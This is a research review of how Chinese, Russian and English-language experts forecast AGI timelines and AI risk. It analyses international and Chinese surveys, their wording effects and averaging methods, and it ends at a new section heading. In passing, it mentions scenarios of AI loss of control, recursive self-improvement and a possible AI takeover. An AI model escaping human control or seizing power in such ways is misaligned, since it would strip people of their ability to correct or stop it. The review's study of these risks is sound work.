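# How Chinese and Russian experts forecast AI progress and risk

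## What is being compared, and the English-language forecasts that serve as a yardstick

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people on most intellectual tasks. Researchers, company heads and officials in many countries forecast when it will arrive, how it will come about and how much harm it could do. The best-known forecasts are in English and come from the United States and Britain. China and Russia also have AI researchers, companies and planning bodies, but they are often absent from English-language debates about the future of AI.

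China and Russia can both influence what happens. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Russia has a large military and a veto in the UN Security Council. A government whose advisers expect AGI within two years, and fear losing control of it, has a reason to bargain with its rivals now, while one whose advisers expect it in 2060 may see an offer to bargain as a ploy to hold its industry back. Misjudging a rival's expectations is also dangerous, because a state that wrongly thinks its rival is rushing to build AGI may start to rush itself.

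Some forecasters already want such a bargain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls for an industry-wide pause in developing the most capable AI, followed by an international agreement. It also warns that if a developer trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe. Even a shared forecast might not produce a deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still choose differently, because their aims, constraints and tolerance of risk differ. Language models drafted this RAND Corporation review, and researchers checked it.

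### Who counts as an expert

Academic researchers know how the systems work and usually have a smaller financial stake in their forecasts than companies do. But they are not trained forecasters, and a specialist in computer vision may have thought little about AI in 2040. Company heads see systems that outsiders have not, but they also use their predictions to raise money and recruit staff. Policy scholars follow governments closely and tend to rely on others for technical knowledge. An official's statement about AGI may be a forecast, an instruction to ministries or a signal to a foreign government, and it is often hard to tell which.

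*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The heads of the leading AI companies, however, predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, dates that most of the panel rejected as too early. A difference between the forecasts of a Chinese chief executive and an American professor may therefore reflect their jobs as well as their countries.

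### Terms, and what a forecast can be about

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, literally "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Russian writers use общий ИИ ("general AI") and сильный ИИ ("strong AI"). "Strong AI" can mislead readers, because the same phrase in English philosophy once meant a machine with a genuine mind.

There is no agreed test of AGI. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Survey researchers often use a more demanding term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second survey term, full automation of labour, is the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. Both survey terms refer to what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

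Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. One possible way to get there is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces better AI systems. If each round speeds up the next enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI ability. The Chinese term, 智能爆炸, is a direct translation and appears in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on an American forecast by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

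Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human power over the future. A disaster that killed millions would not count as existential if humanity recovered.

A forecast can be about a date, a path or a danger. A date forecast, or timeline, usually names the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several milestones people may be timing, including the first system with a given ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A path forecast covers the technical route and the speed of progress, such as whether today's language models will suffice or whether progress will accelerate uncontrollably once AI does its own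 research. A danger forecast covers what could go wrong and how likely it is. An expert's forecast of one kind is often a poor guide to their forecasts of the others. A scientist may expect AGI soon and think it harmless, or think today's methods are a dead end and still fear what eventually replaces them.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest single source of numbers. It reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, of whom 2,778 answered, about 15% of those contacted. Each participant saw only some of the questions. Half estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which that probability would reach given levels. Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers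 and averaged the curves.

The averaged curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, down from 2060 in the 2022 survey, a year earlier. The 50% date for full automation of labour fell from 2164 to 2116. That is about seventy years after the date for HLMI, although the two milestones sound nearly identical, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suspected it was at least partly a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. Answers also varied with the question's format, as people given fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, while people given fixed years put it 34 years away.

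Grace and colleagues asked participants to judge an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument had an "even chance" of being right. But participants gave a median probability of only 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, rising to 60% within thirty years.

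The median participant gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Participants were also randomly assigned one of three more direct questions. Asked whether future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 47% gave at least a 10% chance. Among those asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, 51% did. The second event is a narrower case of the first and can't be more likely, so the difference is due to either chance or wording. Estimates of small probabilities of huge events are very sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed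 by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question.

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published this survey in October 2025, but the answers date from two years earlier. The 50% date for HLMI had moved thirteen years in the fourteen months between the two surveys, so after three years, 2047 is not a reliable guide to what AI researchers think today. The survey remains useful for its size and careful wording.

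### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, runs a more current survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also asks members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, many of the same questions.

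In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

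The 2050 figure applies only if AGI arrives this century. The experts left a 20% chance that it does not, or at least that the panel never agrees it has. By rough arithmetic, including that chance moves the year by which AGI is as likely as not to the later 2050s. The experts were also forecasting what other panellists will say, which is not quite the same as what will be true. According to comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after a critic writing as "titotal" explained an error over a question with this kind of wording.

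There are signs that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. The institute also asked about a benchmark from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks an AI can complete, in hours of skilled human work. When the wave opened, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which reached 3.1 hours.

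A month later, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The estimate rose to 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasters on both sides argued that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. These percentages are not directly comparable with answers to the extinction question in the 2023 survey, because that question included a permanent loss of human power, which might kill no one, while the panel's question counted any AI-related catastrophe with enough deaths, even if it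 was not existential.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small group of American forecasters, is at the early end of the range. It became known through its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025. The title caused some confusion, and the group later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later.

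Their dates have moved a good deal since. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median forecast of late 2029 for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. A new update on 10 November made a larger change. Its forecasters all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

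The main cause was a METR report of 5 November on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast on an internal index since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this is in line with the AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They then projected forward by several methods. Linearly extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Using only the runs of their older model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

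This evidence is serious but narrow. It comes from one company, and most of the tests in the index have clear goals and checkable answers, which much research lacks. 凤凰网 reported that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how difficult the tests are assumed to be, and that METR removed from the public version its specific evidence for ruling out computing power as the cause. METR itself calls the 80% figure a guess. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted any would overturn the conclusion.

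### No English-language consensus

Other commentators who read the same METR report drew different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. He also reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to a Verge report that AI Forecast Ledger logged.

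The LEAP median is later, at 2050. Timing explains some of the gap, because the panel answered half a year before METR's report. Definitions explain some more, because an AI that takes over AI research need not be able to do every office job or be on sale. But definitions can't explain all of it. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI, yet the panel's experts gave AGI a one-in-four chance by 2039, even assuming it comes this century.

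The LEAP panel's experts also disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues calculated that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. The top quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than a tenth. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk. A Chinese scientist who expects AGI in 2035 is therefore early by the standard of the LEAP panel and late by that of the AI Futures Project, but neither comparison is enough to establish a national difference.

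### The evidence on China and Russia

There are four kinds of evidence about what Chinese and Russian experts expect. International surveys use the same questions in many countries, but they mainly reach people who publish at international venues. National surveys and foresight exercises, in which selected experts rank future developments or estimate when they will happen, often for a government, reflect domestic opinion better, but their wording rarely matches that of the English-language questions. Interviews and speeches are plentiful and often vivid, but they over-represent people with a company to promote or a position to protect. Official documents are good evidence of what a state wants done, but weaker evidence of what anyone privately believes.

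China has material of all four kinds. The Russian record is much thinner and relies on foresight exercises, official texts and the remarks of a few prominent people, so one speech or exercise can end up being treated as the view of a whole profession. Even the international surveys are coarse. Grace and colleagues found in 2016, 2022 and 2023 that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, but "Asia" includes many countries besides China.

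## International surveys that separate respondents by region

A 2016 survey found the largest gap between Asia and North America of any survey that records where AI researchers come from. For that survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's content, which limited self-selection by people with strong views about the future of AI.

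The researchers assigned each person to a region by where they took their first degree, which they used as a proxy for country of origin. They found this information on academic websites and LinkedIn. People with Asian first degrees made up 31% of respondents and 34% of a random sample of non-respondents, so unequal response rates probably distorted the regional mix only a little.

The Asian group of 68 people forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, by 2046. The North American group of 64 forecast the same chance within 74 years, by 2090. The European forecast fell in between. The gap was wider between the two countries with the most respondents. The forecast was 28 years for China (36 people) and 76 years for the United States (53 people).

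With groups this small, the country figures could easily be off by many years. The best guide to the uncertainty is a regression that Grace and colleagues ran on individual answers, though it compares regions rather than countries. After controlling for gender, citations, seniority and question format, its coefficients imply that a North American respondent's 50% date was about 2.9 times as far away as an Asian respondent's, with a 95% range of roughly 1.9 to 4.3 times. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain.

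The gap was much less regular for particular jobs. Respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America both expected truck driving to be automatable in about ten years. For surgeons, the Asian group's figure was 31 years and the North American group's was 41. For retail salespeople, the figures were 10 and 20 years. For AI researchers, they were 109 and 124 years, but the European figure was lower than both, at 80.

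### How a group's date is calculated

A figure such as "30 years" is not the answer of a typical person in the group. Grace and colleagues produced it in four steps:

1. Each person gives three pairs of a probability and a year, naming either the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance or the probabilities for set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. A computer fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve comes from a standard family, the gamma distribution, and rises from 0% towards 100% as the years pass.
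3. For every future year, the researchers average the heights of all the curves in the group.
4. The group's date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The third step gives sceptics a lot of influence. In an invented example, ten people each see a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 100, so their average reaches 50% after 30 years. If three of the ten are instead sceptics who see practically no chance of HLMI in the next hundred years, they add almost nothing to the average. The other seven must then each reach 71% before the average reaches 50%, which takes 54 years. With four sceptics, the other six must each reach 83%, which takes 78 years.

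| Years from now (invented example) | Average, no sceptics | Average, three sceptics | Average, four sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 14% | 12% |
| 30 | **50%** | 35% | 30% |
| 54 | 71% | **50%** | 43% |
| 78 | 84% | 58% | **50%** |

The four sceptics in the group of ten have moved the group's date by 48 years, although the other six people still say 30 years. Once the sceptics' probability curves are close to zero, making them more sceptical barely changes the group's date. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years and found that choosing a different number did not change the results.

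Some respondents give very distant dates, which pull the mean far above the median. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016. Among 27 of them who had been free to name their own years, the median 2016 forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 47 years, while the mean was 453.

A few extreme sceptics in North America probably did not produce the whole 44-year gap. The 2016 regression found a large difference even though it used each person's own 50% date, on a logarithmic scale, and a method that limits the influence of outliers. But another reasonable averaging method could have given a gap noticeably different from 44 years.

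### Whether later surveys found the same gap

Researchers have repeated the exercise three times. The Asian group was earlier each time, although the evidence from 2019 is weak.

| Survey year | Replies | Asian group's HLMI date | Full automation of labour minus HLMI, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 44 years before North America | 77 years |
| 2019 | 524 | About 38% sooner than North America | No comparable figure |
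| 2022 | 738 | Significantly before North America, size not given | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 11 years before all other regions combined | 69 years |

For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues contacted authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. They report that Asian-educated respondents gave timelines 49% shorter than North Americans did, but their coefficients are logarithms, and converting them gives a figure closer to 38%, with a 95% range from about 2% to 60%. They ask anyone who cites the result to include a warning, because they tested many personal characteristics at once and some were likely to look important by chance. The regional difference is not statistically significant after the standard correction for this. The 2019 result would be weak evidence of a gap on its own, but it is more credible because the other three results show a difference in the same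 direction.

The 2019 survey also used a definition of HLMI that was easier to meet. Machines had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, instead of at every task. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that this difference makes much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with the other surveys.

AI Impacts, the research group that ran the 2022 survey, returned to the 2016 definition and contacted about 4,271 authors. The group's summary of the survey has no regional results, but Grace and colleagues later reported that the difference between Asia and North America was again statistically significant.

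By 2023 the regional groups were far larger, with 624 people educated in Asia, 499 in Europe and 414 in North America. Grace and colleagues found that the Asian group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The gap in 2016 was 44 years, but that figure compared Asia with North America alone, which had the latest forecast of the main regions. The 2023 figure compares Asia with a pool that includes Europeans, whose forecasts in 2016 were closer to those of Asians. Part of the apparent narrowing may come from this change in comparison group.

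The gap in years probably narrowed, if only because all the forecast dates had moved closer. The whole sample put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023. An eleven-year gap is still large for a 24-year forecast. The full sample's 2023 forecast of 2047 was almost the same as the date the Asian group gave in 2016. Other researchers may have come round to the Asian group's view, but different people answered each time, so the match may be a coincidence.

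Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 2016 participants, which could have shown whether Chinese researchers had changed their minds. But only 84 replied, and about seven of them had undergraduate degrees from China, which is too few to tell.

### Risk

Risk estimates by region come only from the 2023 survey, and they vary with the question asked. When Grace and colleagues asked how good or bad HLMI would be in the long run, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in every region. The Asian group was somewhat more hopeful than North Americans about the other outcomes. It gave a median probability of 15% to an "extremely good" outcome, against 10% for North Americans, and 10% to a merely bad outcome, against 15%.

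Asian respondents gave a median of 10% on the more direct questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Still, neither result supports the idea that researchers from Asia worry less about catastrophe. They expected HLMI sooner, gave more weight to very good outcomes, and put the risk of extinction at least as high as respondents from other regions did.

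### Region compared with wording

In both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, forecasts differed more between questions than between regions. In 2023, the forecast date for full automation of labour (2116) was 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (2047), while the gap between regions was 11 years. In 2016, the gap between the two questions was 77 years and the gap between regions was 44.

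In the 2016 survey, forecasts varied more with the question asked than with the respondents' region. Asian respondents put HLMI 30 years away and full automation 104 years away, while North Americans put them 74 and 169 years away. The answers to the two questions differ by 74 years for Asians and 95 for North Americans, which is more than the regions differ on either question. Only 97 people answered the full-automation question, so its regional figures are rough. Comparing the Asian answer on full automation (104 years) with the North American answer on HLMI (74 years) would wrongly suggest that Asians were more sceptical. The same mistake is easy to make when a Chinese survey and an American one define general AI differently.

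Wording explains only part of the difference between the answers to the two questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full-automation question came after several others about specific jobs, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some participants associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines would be possible.

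The answer format is a cleaner test because the event stays the same. Respondents' background clearly had a larger effect than the format in 2016, but not in 2019 or 2023. In the 2016 regression, naming years instead of probabilities shortened timelines by about 29%, while having an Asian instead of a North American first degree shortened them by about 65%. In 2019 the two effects were similar, at about 43% for format and 39% for degree. In 2023 the format moved the date by 17 years, more than the 11-year regional gap.

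The regional gap also calls for caution because respondents were not randomly assigned to regions. The Asian and North American groups may also have differed in specialism, employer or other ways that the regression did not cover. By contrast, the researchers chose at random who saw which question, so the people in each set should have been alike, and a difference in their answers must come from the questions or from chance.

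### What the regional groups leave out

These surveys combine several countries under "Asia". Of the 68 people in the 2016 Asian group, 36 had studied in China and 20 in India. The later surveys report results for Asia as a whole, so the only forecast specific to China comes from those 36 people, six years before ChatGPT was released. The 11-year gap from 2023 may be larger or smaller for China than for the rest of Asia.

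Many respondents in the Asian group did not work in Asia, because the figures group people by where they earned their first degree. In the 2019 survey, 39% of respondents had first degrees from Asia, but only 12% worked there, while 54% worked in North America. At least two-thirds of the Asian-educated respondents were probably working outside Asia. Zhang and colleagues add that using first degrees misclassifies people's country of origin up to 20% of the time. The surveys are better evidence about researchers who grew up or studied in Asia than about the staff of Chinese laboratories, and they do not compare Chinese researchers who emigrated with those who stayed.

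Conference authors are also only part of the profession. The 2023 survey expanded from two publication venues to six, and the new participants gave similar answers, but it still missed engineers who do not publish and scientists who publish mainly in Chinese. Grace and colleagues estimate that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and that people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Staff at Chinese AI companies, whose expectations may matter most to Chinese policy, belong to both groups and could therefore be underrepresented.

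None of the four surveys reports how many Russians took part or what they predicted. The 2016 respondents came from 43 countries, and Grace and colleagues give separate HLMI curves for the four countries with the most respondents. The smallest of these groups, France, had 16 people, so Russia had at most 16 respondents and may have had none.

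## Surveys carried out inside China

Surveys run inside China reach people whom the international conference surveys mostly miss, such as students, engineers and scientists outside AI. Most of the questions are yes-or-no or measure agreement with a statement, so the answers don't show the year by which respondents think AGI is 50% likely, or the probability they assign to catastrophe. Few respondents were senior AI researchers.

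### When strong AI might arrive

Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023) is the survey that deals most directly with general AI. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned publicly about AI's dangers. He and Sun Kang collected 1,032 valid questionnaires between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They posted the questionnaire online and shared it through the messaging app WeChat, so respondents were volunteers. Respondents could also skip questions. About 29% were AI scholars or worked in AI development, 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% from the humanities and social sciences, and 38% from other professions.

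"Strong AI" in this survey covered both superintelligence and AGI that could do every human task, not just most. More than 76% of the AI scholars and developers thought strong AI could be achieved, and other groups gave similar answers. The most popular date was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

Zeng and Sun added up everyone who had chosen any date, including "after 2120", and got 89%. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, a study of Chinese students, reported instead that around 90% believed strong AI would appear only after 2120, which cannot be right if 2050 was the most popular choice. Zeng and Sun compared the 89% with an earlier survey in which, by their account, 90% of AI scholars expected strong AI by about 2109, and concluded that Chinese scholars may expect it later. But "after 2120" has no end point, so the 89% is the share who expect strong AI at any time, and it doesn't show that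 Chinese scholars expect it later.

The individual dates are not very firm either. Among AI scholars and developers, 88% chose a date, although only about 76% had said that strong AI was possible. Some must have either chosen a date for something they doubted would happen or not answered the earlier question.

The survey also included 63 people with honours from Chinese AI, computing or automation societies or from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. This group is the closest the sample comes to a panel of senior experts. Zeng and Sun asked them to choose the most advanced animal that "autonomous AI", meaning AI that can adapt to challenges in its environment, would match by 2030. About 21% chose the fruit fly, 16% the rat and 5% (three people) humans, while 27% said that autonomous AI could not be achieved by then. In the same group, 81% thought strong AI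 was possible eventually.

All these answers are now five years old, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese scientists expect today.

### Building it despite the danger

Zeng and Sun found that 77% of respondents thought strong AI should be developed, and 68% said it would pose an existential risk to humanity. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. Honours holders were slightly more likely than average to hold each view, at 79% and 72%. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least likely to favour development, at 64%.

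Many of the 68% who answered yes to Zeng and Sun's question must have seen existential risk as possible rather than likely, because about 69% of respondents also thought that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with people. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at only 5% could reasonably have answered yes.

When respondents described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable, with consequences up to and including the destruction of humanity. Many also worried about unemployment, unfairness and a wider gap between rich and poor, and some worried about machines ruling or enslaving people. Honours holders mentioned AI competing with people for resources and attacking those who did not share its ideology.

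It is unclear what respondents meant by uncontrollability. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese writing has no established definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI. The word can mean that a machine fails to work according to its rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. Some respondents may have been thinking of a serious malfunction, and others of an AI that nobody could stop.

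### Polls of researchers

Hannas, Chang and colleagues came closer to a proper poll of researchers in *China AI-Brain Research* (2020), because they chose whom to invite. The team, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contacted nearly 850 scientists in China. Of these, 390 specialised in brain-inspired AI, which models features of biological brains, and 452 were generalists in AI or neuroscience. Only 49 people (5.8%) completed the questionnaire. The survey ran from January to March 2020, during the Spring Festival holiday and the first outbreak of COVID-19.

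Of those 49 people, 74% thought that brain-inspired AI would someday lead to AGI, which the question described as human-equivalent intelligence or better. Of those who did, 63% put AGI more than ten years away. The generalists among them were evenly divided between five to ten years and more than ten, with only about eight people on each side. Specialists were more likely than generalists to expect AGI from this research (83% versus 64%), but also tended to think it would take longer. With about 25 people in each group, neither difference is reliable.

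Nearly everyone (96%) agreed that the safety of future AI required international structures and agreements. A third of specialists, compared with 12% of generalists, said there was no concern about AI safety in China. Hannas and colleagues took this as a sign that the specialists themselves were less concerned. But the question was about the general level of concern in the country, so a very worried scientist could have given the same answer as a complaint.

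Two years later, in *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated these results alongside supportive statements by eleven Chinese scientists and research leaders. They argued that it was hard to deny that Chinese scientists imagine general AI arriving relatively early. The statements add little support for this claim, because none gives a date for general AI. Hannas and colleagues also do not explain how they chose the statements, so readers cannot tell how many sceptical ones they left out.

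Chinese scientists have also consulted experts for planning. A 2017 roadmap by Ruan Meihua and colleagues, which Hannas and colleagues summarise in their earlier report, drew on more than a hundred specialists in neuroscience and brain-inspired AI. It set out research directions, supporting technologies and industries to develop, but did not estimate the chance of reaching AGI by a given year.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey in which a sizeable sample of AI researchers working in China estimated the probability of AGI by given dates or the probability of a catastrophe. The only estimate of when AGI becomes 50% likely still comes from the small Chinese group in the 2016 conference survey.

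### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024. These are China's two leading universities, and many of their graduates go on to influential careers. Corvino and Li recruited volunteers through "Treehole", online forums open only to current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each (up to $2.80). Most of the students were presumably not AI specialists.

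Of the respondents, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. Half thought that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, while a third did not. Tsinghua students reported being more familiar with AI than Peking University students, but were less likely to expect this.

Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. They ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy, which 27% put first. These results are compatible, since a student can think AI is less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and still worry more about AI causing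 extinction than about it spreading misinformation.

The 17% is far below the 68% in Zeng and Sun's survey, and much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Zeng and Sun asked about the risk from strong AI, so respondents could imagine that it already existed. Corvino and Li asked about AI in general, and half of their students did not expect it ever to surpass people. The students could also choose a neutral answer, and 19% did. Citing only one of these surveys could make educated Chinese people look either very worried about AI or hardly worried at all.

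### Comparing the students with Americans

Corvino and Li based their questionnaire mainly on a 2023 poll of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and also borrowed from a 2023 American poll by YouGov.

| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2023 | Match between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI's effects in daily life | 49% worried little or not at all, 31% worried | 72% worried little or not at all (Rethink Priorities) | Same wording, translated |
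| Most likely causes of human extinction | AI ranked last | AI ranked last (Rethink Priorities) | Nearly identical |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agreed, 33% disagreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) | Different answer scale |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought it very or somewhat likely (YouGov) | Similar wording, different answer scale |
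| Pause large AI systems for six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against (Rethink Priorities); 58–61% for, 19–23% against (YouGov) | Similar, with differences in framing |
| Government should regulate AI | 85% for, 6% against | 70% for, 21% against (Rethink Priorities) | Similar |

The two most closely matched questions do not show that the Chinese students were less worried than the Americans. The students were somewhat more worried about AI in daily life. Even if neutral answers are counted as unworried, 69% of the Chinese students were unworried, compared with 72% of the Americans. Both groups ranked AI last among the possible causes of extinction.

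The answer scale alone could account for the gap on whether AI will surpass people. Another 17.5% of the students were neutral or uncertain, and many of them might have chosen "moderately likely" if the scale had offered it. The larger gaps on a pause and on the threat to humanity are harder to dismiss. But the pause question came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023, and the letter was no longer news a year later.

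The comparison is also between elite students and a whole adult population. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 20 countries in which younger and better-educated people were more positive about AI. Some of the students' optimism may therefore reflect their age and education, and a survey of students at Harvard and MIT would be a fairer comparison.

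### Optimism beyond the universities

General opinion polls suggest that optimism about AI in China extends beyond students. Corvino and Li cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which 78% of Chinese respondents, but only 35% of Americans, saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. In a later KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of people in China said the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*. These are opinions about AI as a whole, including products people already use, and someone who likes those products may still fear superintelligence.

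Brauner and colleagues asked more specific questions about the future, but surveyed only 60 people from China and 52 from Germany, whom they recruited through their own social networks. One Chinese graduate student passed the survey link to friends, colleagues and family. Each participant rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the statements were. The Chinese group saw more benefit and less risk than the German group, and judged the imagined developments more favourably.

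The results for single statements are much weaker, because only about a dozen people from each country rated each one. On a scale from −100 to +100, the Chinese group gave a risk score of 7 to AI that humans can no longer control, and the German group gave it 70. But the Chinese group gave a higher risk score than the German group to AI that is more intelligent than humans, 40 compared with 15. The Chinese group was also mostly female and the German group mostly male. The study somewhat supports the idea that educated Chinese people feel more positive about AI than educated Germans do, but it can't establish what people in either country think about losing control of it.

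### Pauses, regulation and cooperation

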